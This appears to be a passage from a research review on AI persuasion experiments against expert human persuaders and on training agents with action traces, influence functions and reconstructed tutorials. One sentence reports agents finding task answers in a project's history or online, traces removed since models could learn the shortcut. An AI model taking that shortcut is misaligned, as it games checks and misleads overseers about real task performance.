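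### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, researchers were comparing models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations, in which participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Opus. Randomly chosen laypeople could win £10 for persuading, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

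| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | The tournament, about 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues, a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

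The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could have been chance. In the experiments with laypeople and debaters, no individual was more persuasive than the AI average by more than chance would explain.

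The AI had a large advantage in speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The researchers therefore held some models to roughly the debaters' length and pace. These models' estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. But the number of claims can't fully explain the effect, because the coached debaters matched the restricted AI with only about 4.6 per conversation, estimated from the size of their improvement. They must have chosen their claims better or done something else that the count doesn't measure.

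AI was also better than people at persuading participants to give money. In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £820,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than giving from a bank account, so the result may not hold for larger sums.

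When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The test at human speed matters more for the imbalance explanation than the headline result does. The difference between the AI and the best debaters came from how fast the AI could write, which doesn't depend on having read persuasive text. This still leaves unexplained how a model became as persuasive as a coached champion at the champion's own pace. The AI reached that remarkable level of skill without training aimed at persuasion, since these were general-purpose models with written instructions.

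### Was the ability already there?

Much of the measured improvement in persuasion came after pretraining, so the pretraining corpus alone doesn't explain it. About a third of the small Llama model's final effect came from the reward model. About a quarter of the newer GPT-4o version's effect came from whatever changed since the older version. For models instructed to use facts, that instruction accounted for about a fifth of the effect.

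Defenders of the explanation can reasonably reply that these later steps were too slight to have created the skill. The reward model only chose among replies that Llama had already written, so Llama could already produce every persuasive sentence in them. An instruction to use evidence adds no knowledge. In a 2024 pilot study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 10,000 general examples of instructions and answers, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between it and the version that Meta had post-trained far more extensively. Coverage theory predicts quick gains of this kind when good responses are already fairly common.

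The reply makes a convincing case that most of the ability was there before anyone trained or instructed a model specifically to persuade well. It is less convincing about where the ability came from, because a model can learn fluent prose and facts from text that isn't written to persuade. Familiar forms of argument, such as conceding a small point before disputing a larger one, are more closely tied to persuasive text. Editorials and forum debates are full of them, but they also appear in textbooks and court judgments.

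Part of the ability may need little explanation, because making a coherent case to a stranger for fifteen minutes is apparently enough to change some minds. In the 2026 experiments, randomly chosen people with no preparation moved opinion by 4.7 points, more than a third of what the AI achieved.

A fair test would be to train two models on the same number of tokens, replacing the promotion and opinion in one corpus with neutral explanations of the same subjects. Both models would then receive the same general post-training and talk with people, with a limit on the number of claims they could make. If the model trained without persuasive text persuaded people just as well, the composition of the corpus would matter much less than the explanation implies. Myntti and colleagues needed about 10,750 hours of processor time for each of their models, which a university could afford. But a model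 that small, trained on only 100 billion tokens, might wander off the subject too often to persuade anyone, so the experiment would probably need larger models and a developer willing to pay for them.

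## Experiments that add action traces to training

If agents fall short because pretraining contains few action traces, then adding traces before post-training should improve them more than adding the same amount of other text. The comparison matters because extra training on almost any relevant material may improve a model. Singhal and colleagues came closest to this test in October 2026, when they gave two copies of a model equal amounts of mid-training. The copy whose mid-training data was about a tenth traces later solved 63.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the copy without traces solved 60.5%.

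Other studies report gains of up to 14 points on a single benchmark, but they mostly compare a model that had extra training with one that did not. In the main studies, both models were also trained on traces during post-training, so the experiments test whether earlier or additional traces help. None compares an agent trained on traces with one trained without any.

### How a trace becomes training data

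To train on a trace, a developer writes it out as one long text. The text usually starts with general instructions, a list of the available tools and the task, followed by the agent's thoughts and commands and each tool's response. If a model learned to predict all of this, as it does in ordinary pretraining, it would spend much of its training on test results, because a short command to run a program's tests can return hundreds of lines of output.

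Many developers therefore use loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens out of the error calculation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajLong*, write the error as

L = −(1/Σₜ mₜ) Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 if token xₜ counts and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent wrote 500 tokens of a 5,000-token trace, and only those count, L is the average error on the 500. The model still reads the other 4,500 but doesn't have to predict them.

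There is also a case for training the model to predict all the text in a trace, including command output. To predict what a command will return, a model must learn something about what the command does. Masked text also takes computing power to process, even though the model doesn't learn to predict it.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to mask tool responses, which means leaving them out of the error calculation. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained a model on 100 billion tokens with and without masking. After identical post-training, the model solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified with masking and 27.5% without it. Peng and colleagues found that masking slightly lowered scores on six of seven benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where the score fell from 53.6% to 53.2%. They had cleaned up the tool responses before training, which may have made the responses more useful to learn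 from.

A developer who tried only one version could therefore misjudge how much traces help. *IQuest-Q1* describes a more flexible approach that sets the mask for individual tokens instead of excluding everything a tool returns.

### Replacing other text with traces

The equal-budget experiment used Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained one copy on their full mixture and another on the mixture without traces, each for 100 billion tokens. A third copy had no mid-training. They then trained all three copies to imitate the same agent examples, using 100 billion tokens for each copy.

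The table gives the percentage of tasks each copy solved. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tasks require an agent to work by typing commands.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| 100 billion tokens without traces | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| 100 billion tokens including traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

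The copy trained with traces did best on all three, while the other text barely helped on two and may have hurt on the third. But there was only one training run of each kind, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so its 6.6-point gap is about six tasks. After a shorter post-training of 33 billion tokens, the advantage from traces was 1.8 points on the first benchmark, 8.4 on the second and 0.3 on the third. These results are fairly convincing evidence that traces help, but they don't firmly establish how much.

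Much of the text without traces consisted of partial records of work, so the result also gives some idea of whether such records can substitute for complete ones. Mid-training largely on these records and whole code repositories added about one point on the two SWE-bench tests.

Training on the partial records did improve the model's ability to reconstruct files from their edit history. In a separate comparison of 10-billion-token runs, making commit data half of the mixture raised the share of files the model could reconstruct exactly from 1.3% to 29.8%. So a model can become much better at following other people's edits to a program without becoming much better at editing one itself.

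The traces also differed from the text they replaced in that models had produced them and they used the same chat format as the post-training examples. Some of their value may have come from early practice with that format. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that mid-training teaches a model the basic rules for calling tools, so the model can largely skip an early phase of reinforcement learning spent correcting format errors. But familiarity with the format is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because both of the mid-trained Nemotron copies later had 100 billion tokens of practice, which should have been plenty to learn it.

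The full trace collection has about 39 billion tokens, more than one million traces and 30 million tool calls, which averages no more than about 30 calls per trace. In an early sample of 859,176 traces, 54% had ten or fewer agent turns and only 14% had more than 50. Even a very large collection can therefore contain relatively few long tasks.

Singhal and colleagues also applied the recipe to a larger model with 120 billion parameters. After 280 billion tokens of mid-training and the same post-training as before, its score on DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer tasks, rose from 11.7% to 15.7%. Its SWE-bench Verified score rose by only 1.4 points, and its scores on two other software benchmarks fell by one or two points. This fits the idea that missing traces matter most on long tasks. However, they did not run a comparison without traces at this size, so the other 90% of the mixture could have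 produced the gain.

### Larger gains with weaker comparisons

Researchers were adding agent data to mid-training well before the Nemotron experiment. In early 2025, *Hephaestus* introduced a corpus of 103 billion tokens covering 76,537 programming interfaces, with both tool manuals and records of tool use. Later that year, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AgentFounder, an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web.

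AgentFounder started from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Its mid-training had one stage of about 200 billion tokens, with texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and another of 100 billion, with texts of up to 128,000. Su and colleagues then post-trained both the mid-trained model and the original Qwen model on each of three sets of examples. Mid-training improved the average score over four benchmarks by 5.8, 6.1 and 6.5 points, so the benefit didn't depend on one particular set of examples. The gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 1 to 14.3 points.

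They also varied the amount of mid-training. The average success rate within three attempts rose from 54.2% with no mid-training to 62.2% after 315 billion tokens. Nearly half of that gain came from the first 15 billion tokens, which suggests that a model can get much of the benefit of this data fairly quickly.

Peng and colleagues report a larger improvement in programming. They mid-trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 10 billion tokens of traces and 30 billion tokens of background text. After post-training, the model solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.1% for a copy that received only the post-training.

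The background text may have contributed much of that gain, because it included code, repositories and logs. In another run, where the 10 billion tokens came only from search tasks, the model still reached 50.3% on the programming benchmark, which is 8.2 of the 11.5 points gained. Either habits learned in searching carry over to programming, or the background text produced most of the gain. A run with 40 billion tokens of background text would help distinguish these possibilities.

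*daVinci-Prover* (2026) extends the approach to agents that write formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. Mid-training raised both tested models' average success on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems, by about five points, measured after one pass through the post-training examples.

| Study | Starting model | Mid-training tokens | Compared with | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
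| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion parameters | 100 billion | The same amount without traces | 3.0 on SWE-bench Verified |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | About 300 billion | No mid-training | 5.8 to 6.5 on average over four benchmarks |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 40 billion, including 10 billion of traces | No mid-training | 11.5 on SWE-bench Verified |
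| *daVinci-Prover* | Models with 9 and 35 billion parameters | – | No mid-training | 5.3 and 5.1 on miniF2F |

The study with the best comparison had the smallest gain, but the stricter comparison isn't the main reason. The Nemotron model gained only 3.8 points even when compared with a copy that had no mid-training. It also started from 59.7% on SWE-bench Verified, while the Qwen model started from 42.1% and had more room to improve.

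### Whether a model needs the whole trace

The model improved even though some of the added data wasn't complete traces. To produce much of AgentFounder's data, Su and colleagues collected facts from web pages and old search results, wrote questions that required several of those facts, and had a model write a plan and a first tool call for each question. They never ran the tool calls, so these examples contain an action but no observation.

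Another model removed plans that seemed unlikely to find the necessary facts, which raised the share of sound plans from half to 82%. The researchers also included worked answers, in which a model reasoned through a question using facts it had been given.

The researchers also turned real traces into a different kind of example. At each step, a model generated several alternatives to the agent's action. The text listed all the options in random order, then gave the agent's choice and the real response. It ended by stating whether the whole attempt had succeeded. This let the researchers use failed traces that they would otherwise have discarded.

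The table compares models trained on each kind of data and then given the same post-training. BrowseComp questions are about facts that are hard to find on the web, and GAIA has more varied questions for an assistant with tools.

| Mid-training | BrowseComp, English (%) | BrowseComp, Chinese (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 |
| 50 billion tokens of plans and worked answers | 31.4 | 37.0 | 72.8 |
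| 50 billion tokens, with reworked traces included | 31.4 | 40.1 | 69.9 |

Plans and worked answers account for nearly all of the improvement. Including reworked traces raised the score on one benchmark by three points and lowered it on another by three, and three points on GAIA is only three questions. In a separate comparison by Su and colleagues, a run on what appears to be the same mixture scored 34.3% on the Chinese benchmark instead of 40.1%, so small score differences here are weak evidence of a real effect.

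This doesn't fit well with the argument that observations are the essential part of a trace. But all three models were post-trained on complete traces. They may have lacked practice at planning most, and the post-training examples may have provided enough observations.

Complete traces may still have some advantage. With the total held at 50 billion tokens, two-stage training that kept long traces whole produced an average score 3.3 points higher than training that cut them off at 32,000 tokens. Training on longer texts could also explain that result.

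Peng and colleagues broke traces down further. For one version of their data, they gathered the files, search results and program output that an agent had seen at different points in a task, then wrote questions that required the model to combine them. A model trained on this material solved 52.1% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the 53.6% for a model trained on unaltered traces. Adding questions about where something appeared in a trace and how a file had changed over time raised the score to 54.4%. Traces may help partly because they are long texts whose parts depend on each other, and agents have to keep track of a lot of information.

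Training on finished code can improve a model's ability to recover from errors. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) uses a mid-training task in which the model fills in a missing part of a program using the code on either side. The paper compares two 14-billion-parameter agents that had the same post-training, only one of which had this mid-training. Both agents ran into an error in nearly nine out of ten attempts. The agent with the mid-training went on to solve the task in 28.8% of those attempts, compared with 24.8% for the agent without it.

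The second agent was also more persistent. Its attempts averaged 23.6 steps, compared with 15.1 for the first agent, and it made more than twice as many edits per solved task. It may have recovered more often mainly because it kept trying, which is useful but different from understanding what went wrong.

These results weaken the claim that only traces can prepare a model to act. But the researchers turned finished text into exercises that required planning, combining evidence or filling gaps, so the results don't show that ordinary finished text is enough. When Singhal and colleagues used software records mostly in their natural form, the gains were small.

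### How predictable an agent's actions are

If traces are unfamiliar to a base model (a model that has had no post-training), it should be bad at predicting what an agent will do next. *IQuest-Q1* tests this with bits per byte on agent traces held out from training. For a passage of B bytes, where a byte is roughly one character of English, the measure is

BPB = −(1/B) Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

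Bits per byte is the usual prediction error, calculated with base-2 logarithms and divided by the length of the passage in bytes instead of tokens. Models divide text into tokens differently, so counting bytes makes them easier to compare. A lower value means the model predicted the text better. Measuring it takes much less compute than testing an agent because the model only processes traces and doesn't have to complete tasks.

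*IQuest-Q1* gives no values, but Singhal and colleagues used a similar measure before and after mid-training. In traces from DeepSWE, they scored only the agent's turns that most affected the outcome, and they left out the formatting of tool calls, which would otherwise have dominated the score.

| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Decisive turns in traces (bits per byte) | Code repositories (bits per byte) |
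|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 0.171 | 0.238 |
| After 100 billion tokens | 0.144 | 0.228 |
| After 500 billion tokens | 0.140 | 0.217 |

The first 100 billion tokens reduced the value by 16% for traces and 4% for code. For an average 100-byte passage from a decisive turn, the reduction is 2.7 bits, so the model assigned the passage about six and a half times its previous probability. The model seems to have had more left to learn about agents' actions than about code, as the explanation predicts.

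Traces were easier for the model to predict than code even before mid-training, but this doesn't mean that the model was more familiar with traces. An agent's commands often repeat file names and text that it has just read, so even a model that has seen few traces can predict them easily. The change in the measure is therefore more informative than its starting value, but it can't be credited entirely to traces because the measured runs also included the other software data.

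Better prediction doesn't guarantee a better agent. Singhal and colleagues found that bits per byte didn't correlate closely enough with results after post-training to guide their choice of data. Predicting a competent agent's trace also doesn't test whether a model can cope with its own mistakes.

### After more training and with different tools

The advantage from mid-training seems to last through the post-training researchers have tried. Singhal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their 100-billion-token Nemotron model and on the copy without mid-training. The mid-trained model began two points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and was 2.6 points ahead after 20 training steps, at 63.0% to 60.4%. Each model had only one run, which was too short to show whether thousands of steps would have closed the gap. In *daVinci-Prover*, the gains lasted through five passes over the post-training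 examples.

Traces can also help when they are added during post-training. When Peng and colleagues skipped mid-training and instead replaced 30% of the post-training data with questions made from traces, the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, rose from 24.2% to 31.1%. Mid-training on such questions, together with the background text, had raised it to 36.4%. Replacing the data therefore produced more than half of that gain without increasing the amount of post-training. A gap in the pretraining corpus looks less serious if a developer can fill much of it during post-training.

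The largest benefit in the Nemotron experiment appeared when the researchers changed the agent harness, the program that gives a model its tools and passes back their responses. Harnesses differ in their tool names and request formats. Singhal and colleagues tested the same three copies of the model on SWE-bench Verified with six harnesses. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Harness | No mid-training | Mid-training without traces | Mid-training with traces |
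|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands (used in the main tests) | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

Including traces added 3 points with OpenHands and an average of 11 with the other five harnesses. Because people use open models with many different tools, a test with a single harness can badly underestimate what traces contribute.

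Some of the gain comes from practice with particular tools. Codex gained the most from traces, and it also supplied the largest share of them in the early sample (19%). But Pi and Hermes gained 11.1 and 6.7 points, and they aren't among the harnesses named in that sample. Unless their traces were among the few with unknown or generic labels, the model had learned something about using tools in general.

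Training on traces from too few sources can also lead a model to misuse unfamiliar tools. *IQuest-Q1* reports that its model made 35 faulty tool calls in a single long task because it used the wrong names and settings for such tools. The paper attributes these errors to training data that was heavily biased towards one way of writing tool calls.

Almost all of these tests involve software, web searches or mathematics. AgentFounder scored slightly higher than Alibaba's own post-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B on a benchmark of general tool use (70.0% vs. 67.2%), but the two models also had different post-training. These results provide little evidence about whether training on a million programming traces would help an agent run a fundraiser.

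### What model-made traces prove

Models produced most of the traces in these experiments, and they were often stronger than the model being trained. In the Nemotron study, the mid-training traces included output from earlier "teacher" models, and the model GLM-5.2 wrote most of the post-training examples. The students may therefore have learned more than how to act, because a good teacher's traces also contain its knowledge of programming, its reasoning and its judgement about which problems to tackle first.

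This makes even the equal-budget comparison less conclusive. The text without traces was mostly human-written, so the two mid-trained copies differed in who wrote their data as well as in whether they had seen steps. A better control would have the same teacher solve the same tasks, then train one student on the full traces and another on only the finished solutions with explanations, up to the same number of tokens. If the second student did as well, the teacher's knowledge would matter more than its record of actions. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.

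Synthetic traces come from teacher models, and the first teacher must have been able to complete some tasks without many traces from other models. Human traces were scarce too, so it must have relied on partial records, instructions, general knowledge, a few demonstrations, practice, or some combination of these. This rules out the strongest form of the explanation, that agents can't become competent without reading a great many records of people at work.

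A model that succeeds only occasionally can still produce a good training set if something checks its work. *IQuest-Q1* describes running an agent on more than one million software tasks and keeping the traces that were valid and complete. If an agent solved only one task in ten, a single attempt at each of a million tasks would give about 100,000 successful traces, and an agent trained on those might solve more tasks in the next round. Running the tasks' software produces the observations that are missing from web text, and the tests show whether each attempt succeeded.

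On this account, the shortage of traces delayed agents but didn't stop them. Agents had to succeed sometimes before developers could mass-produce traces. The experiments show that extra traces help once a teacher exists, but they can't show how much earlier a teacher would have appeared if the web had contained plenty of work logs.

Selection can fail when the check is poor. Singhal and colleagues had to remove traces in which the agent found the answer in a project's history or on the internet, since a model trained on them might learn to do the same. Developers can at least run tests on a finished program, but it would be much harder to tell which of a million attempts at a fundraising campaign a model should imitate.

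## Whether procedures can be learned from finished text

The shortage of action traces would matter much less if models could learn procedures from text that describes them without recording anyone carrying them out. The web has plenty of such text, including recipes, textbook explanations of how to solve equations, and computer programs, which are themselves sets of instructions. A model that could learn skills from this material might need only a few traces.

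The evidence supports this objection for short, exact procedures. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested it most directly in *Programming by Backprop*. Their model learned to run a program after training on its code alone, but it first had to practise on other programs and still gave the right answer only 37% of the time. For longer tasks, researchers have mostly used a model to rebuild the steps that finished text leaves out, then trained agents on the result. This has improved the agents, but the rebuilt steps contain few of the mistakes and surprises of real work.

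### Tracing an answer back to its documents

To find out whether a model learned a skill from a particular document, a researcher could remove the document, train the model again and see what changed. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. The influence of document x is

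I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's error on the document. The gradient, ∇, gives the effect of a small increase in each parameter. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average error over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. If it curves sharply, one document can't move the parameters far.

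Suppose a model has one parameter, and increasing it raises the answer's log-probability at a rate of 2 and lowers the error on the document at a rate of 0.5. If H is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25. The influence is positive because the same change to the parameter helps the model both predict the document and give the answer. Real models have billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate H.

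### Where simple mathematics comes from

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents from the pretraining corpus, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked for the height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved finding the slope of a line between two points, solving simple equations, or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

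The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found the result of an intermediate step, which the models could have copied, in lower-ranked documents in the sample.

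The models seem to have learned a method instead. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others too, even though the numbers were different. This pattern was absent for most factual questions and for most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that gave the method as code or a formula. One was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

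Code had an especially large influence on reasoning. Relative to their share of the corpus, documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected, and other code appeared about twice as often. But code was also over-represented among the documents that most reduced the probability of the models' answers, so adding more code wouldn't necessarily help.

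These results favour the objection, because a JavaScript function is finished text and the models could apply its method to new numbers. But the problems were only a few lines long. Each question contained everything the model needed, and nothing changed while it worked, so it never had to respond to an unexpected error message. Ruis and colleagues also chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so their study can't explain why models fail at harder tasks.

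Another limitation is that Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the corpus, which could have missed the documents that matter most for reasoning if those documents are very rare. They think this is unlikely, partly because the top-ranked documents were so clearly relevant.

### How reliable influence scores are

Later work gives some reason to be cautious about the rankings. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained some small models on a full corpus and others on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then looked at what the second group had failed to learn and checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

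The results depended heavily on the pattern. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the easiest pattern to trace, but at most 30% contained reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. For facts, the figure was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help a model learn to write that a boy hurt himself.

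Influence functions can therefore miss sentences that state an answer, which makes it less significant that Ruis and colleagues rarely found answers to their reasoning questions. The contrast between reasoning and factual questions is harder to dismiss, because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. The models in the later study were also much smaller than Command R and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

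Even retraining experiments can be hard to interpret. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, accuracy on facts that the corpus supported fell by less than four points. The models could often still get the answer from the remaining text. Removing every trace or tutorial from a corpus might have a similarly small effect if models could learn the same skills from other text.

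*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) also applies influence functions to harder mathematics and programming problems. It studies fine-tuning on reasoning written by a stronger model, so it doesn't test what a model can learn from ordinary web text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the documents that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

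### Learning to carry out an instruction

Cook and colleagues avoided the problems of influence scores by controlling what their models trained on. They generated short Python functions that performed arithmetic with loops and conditions. The models trained on both the code and worked examples of running it for 100 functions, and on only the code for another 100. The models then had to work out what functions in the second group would return for particular inputs, without the code in the prompt.

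Training on the second group's code alone helped little. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, reached its 37% accuracy only after learning from the first group how code relates to behaviour. After that, the code of a new function was as useful as up to 100 worked examples. This suggests that models need some demonstrations, but not of every task. An agent that had learned from a few traces how written instructions relate to events on a screen might then learn much more from thousands of manuals.

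A second version of the experiment reversed the order. The models first trained on the code of every function, then practised running half of the functions. They became able to run the other half too, and reinforcement learning worked better for this than imitation. Agents are usually trained in a similar order, reading many instructions in pretraining and practising later. If the same thing happens on a larger scale, post-training on traces may improve models partly by teaching them to use knowledge they already had.

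This order of training helped less with programming problems from the website LeetCode. Models that had read the code for the test problems did no better than models that had only practised on the other problems. Cook and colleagues suggest that reading the code added little because the models already knew such problems well.

The experiment was also easier than real work. A Python function specifies every step and always gives the same result for the same input. Most instructions on the web are in ordinary language, from which the models learned less than they did from code, and they often leave gaps for the reader to fill. A manual might include the step "restart the service" without mentioning that the restart sometimes fails.

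Language models may get some of their ability to follow steps from sources other than human writing. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a brief warm-up on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved later training on language, code and mathematics.

An agent can also consult instructions while it works, which reduces the need to learn them in training. Cook and colleagues found that models ran a program more reliably when its code was in the prompt. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) applies this idea by giving an agent relevant steps from tutorial videos during a task. The agent still has to notice when its screen doesn't match the tutorial and decide what to do.

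### Inferring the thinking behind a text

A developer can add the missing steps to the training text instead of relying on the model to work them out. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text as the compressed result of thinking that its author didn't write down. They split mathematical web pages into short passages and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to each one. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages and the inferred thoughts together.

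If X is a passage and Z is the thought behind it, the model learns the probability of both:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

The model learned to produce a thought and then a passage that follows from it. In about half the examples, the thought came after the passage, so the model also learned to infer thoughts from text.

The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved after training for 8 billion tokens. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school-level word problems.

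| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 billion tokens of different web pages | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| The 480 million tokens, rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| The 480 million tokens, with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Adding thoughts helped more than providing about 17 times as much original text. Much of the gain probably came from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of mathematics, because its rewritten pages also helped a great deal.

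Ruan and colleagues reduced this dependence on a stronger model by having TinyLlama write its own thoughts, after a start on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage it wrote four possible thoughts and gave each a weight:

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

Here q(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes that thought after seeing the passage. The procedure then picked one thought at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If there were only two thoughts, equally plausible and equally likely to be written, but one made the passage three times as probable, the procedure would pick that one 75% of the time.

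The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and stayed well above those of models trained on the original pages with the same amount of computing power. This is good evidence that finished text contains more than ordinary training extracts from it. The process may have had a drawback, since scores on GSM8K fell over successive rounds when the researchers tested the models without further fine-tuning.

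This method suits mathematics because a capable reader can often deduce a missing step from the lines around it, but nobody could deduce from a fundraising letter which donors didn't reply to an earlier draft. Ruan and colleagues call the thoughts in their method "myopic" because each one explains only a short passage and may miss the larger plan behind a long document.

### Rebuilding traces from tutorials and code

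Tutorials are easier to convert into action traces because the main thing they lack is observations. In *Synatra* (2024), Ou and colleagues had a language model make up the web pages that a person following a tutorial might see. They also had the model invent tasks for real web pages. Each demonstration cost about three cents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 of them did better than the older GPT-3.5 on WebArena's simulated websites.

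Xu and colleagues' AgentTrek method costs far more, at about 55 cents per trace, because an agent follows each tutorial in a real browser and another model checks whether it succeeded. The traces therefore contain real observations. If a website has moved a button since someone wrote the tutorial, the trace includes the new page and how the agent responded. Xu and colleagues found that training on these traces improved agents' planning and their ability to locate the right part of a page.

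Software repositories don't list the steps taken to write them. Zeng and colleagues gave a model about 300,000 repositories and had it simulate how a team might have written each one. One simulated agent wrote a task description and decided the order in which to create the files. Others planned each file, read the files it depended on and then wrote it. To limit made-up content, the researchers replaced the simulated contents of files with the real ones. The process produced 4 billion tokens of traces without running any software.

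They also tried to improve the simulated thoughts. For each thought, a model wrote two alternatives, and the better one replaced the original if it made the real code easier to predict. After three rounds, the average repository had gone from about 4,900 tokens of code to a trace of about 12,100 tokens.

The researchers then trained versions of Llama-3-8B for 20 billion tokens each. Only 12% of the training text differed between versions, so this was a fair test of whether traces are better training data than the code they came from. The first three benchmarks in the table test programming, and APTBench tests skills agents need, such as planning and choosing tools. All figures are percentages.

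| Benchmark | Original code | Rebuilt traces | Rebuilt traces with improved thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 |
| APTBench | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

Most of the gains are small. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the best model solved only four more than the model trained on the original code. The improvement on APTBench, the closest of these tests to real agent work, was about one point.

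One likely reason is that the traces leave out trial and error. The researchers inserted the final version of every file, so the simulated programmers get each one right at the first attempt and never see a test fail or abandon a bad design. The method therefore recovers much more of the planning than of the debugging.

### Recovering actions from video

The long records of computer work that people publish are usually videos. A recording shows real screens in the right order, so it has the observations that tutorials and repositories lack, but it usually doesn't include a log of the actions. A viewer can see the pointer resting on a button but may have to infer the click from what happens next.

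In 2022, Baker and colleagues showed in *Video PreTraining* that a model could infer players' actions from Minecraft videos on a large scale. Their inverse dynamics model inferred each action from what the screen showed before and after it. This is easier than deciding what to do, because the result is already visible. If a menu has just opened, someone probably clicked on it. The researchers then trained another model to imitate the inferred actions.

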